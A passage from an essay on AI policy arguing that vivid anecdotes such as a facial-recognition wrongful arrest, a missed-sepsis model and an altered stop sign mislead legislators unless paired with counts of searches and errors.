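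Robert Williams's arrest shows the more basic limitation. It proves that facial recognition can contribute to a wrongful arrest, but not how often this happens. If a police force runs 10,000 searches a year, his story would be equally true whether those searches led to one wrongful arrest or a hundred. A legislator might require officers to find further evidence before an arrest if there were one, but stop the police from using the software if there were a hundred. To choose between these responses, she needs the number of searches and the number of errors.

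Some common failures don't make good stories, so policymakers may think they are rare. This error may be as serious as the one people often worry about, which is that a vivid case will make a rare failure seem common. At Michigan, the first version of Epic's sepsis model missed most sepsis cases, but a patient for whom no alert sounded would have had no reason to suspect the software. Journalists had no villain or dramatic moment to describe. The altered stop sign makes a better story because it has a villain, a dramatic moment and a photograph, although attacks on commercial cars have had mixed results. Legislators who learn mainly from stories will probably hear too much about attackers and too little about alert thresholds and changes in patient populations.

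Advocates can still use stories, but this is a reason to be careful about where they come from. The Michigan researchers counted the missed cases, so an advocate who describes one of those patients can also say how many others there were and whether this patient was typical. An advocate who starts from a newspaper report usually can't provide that information.
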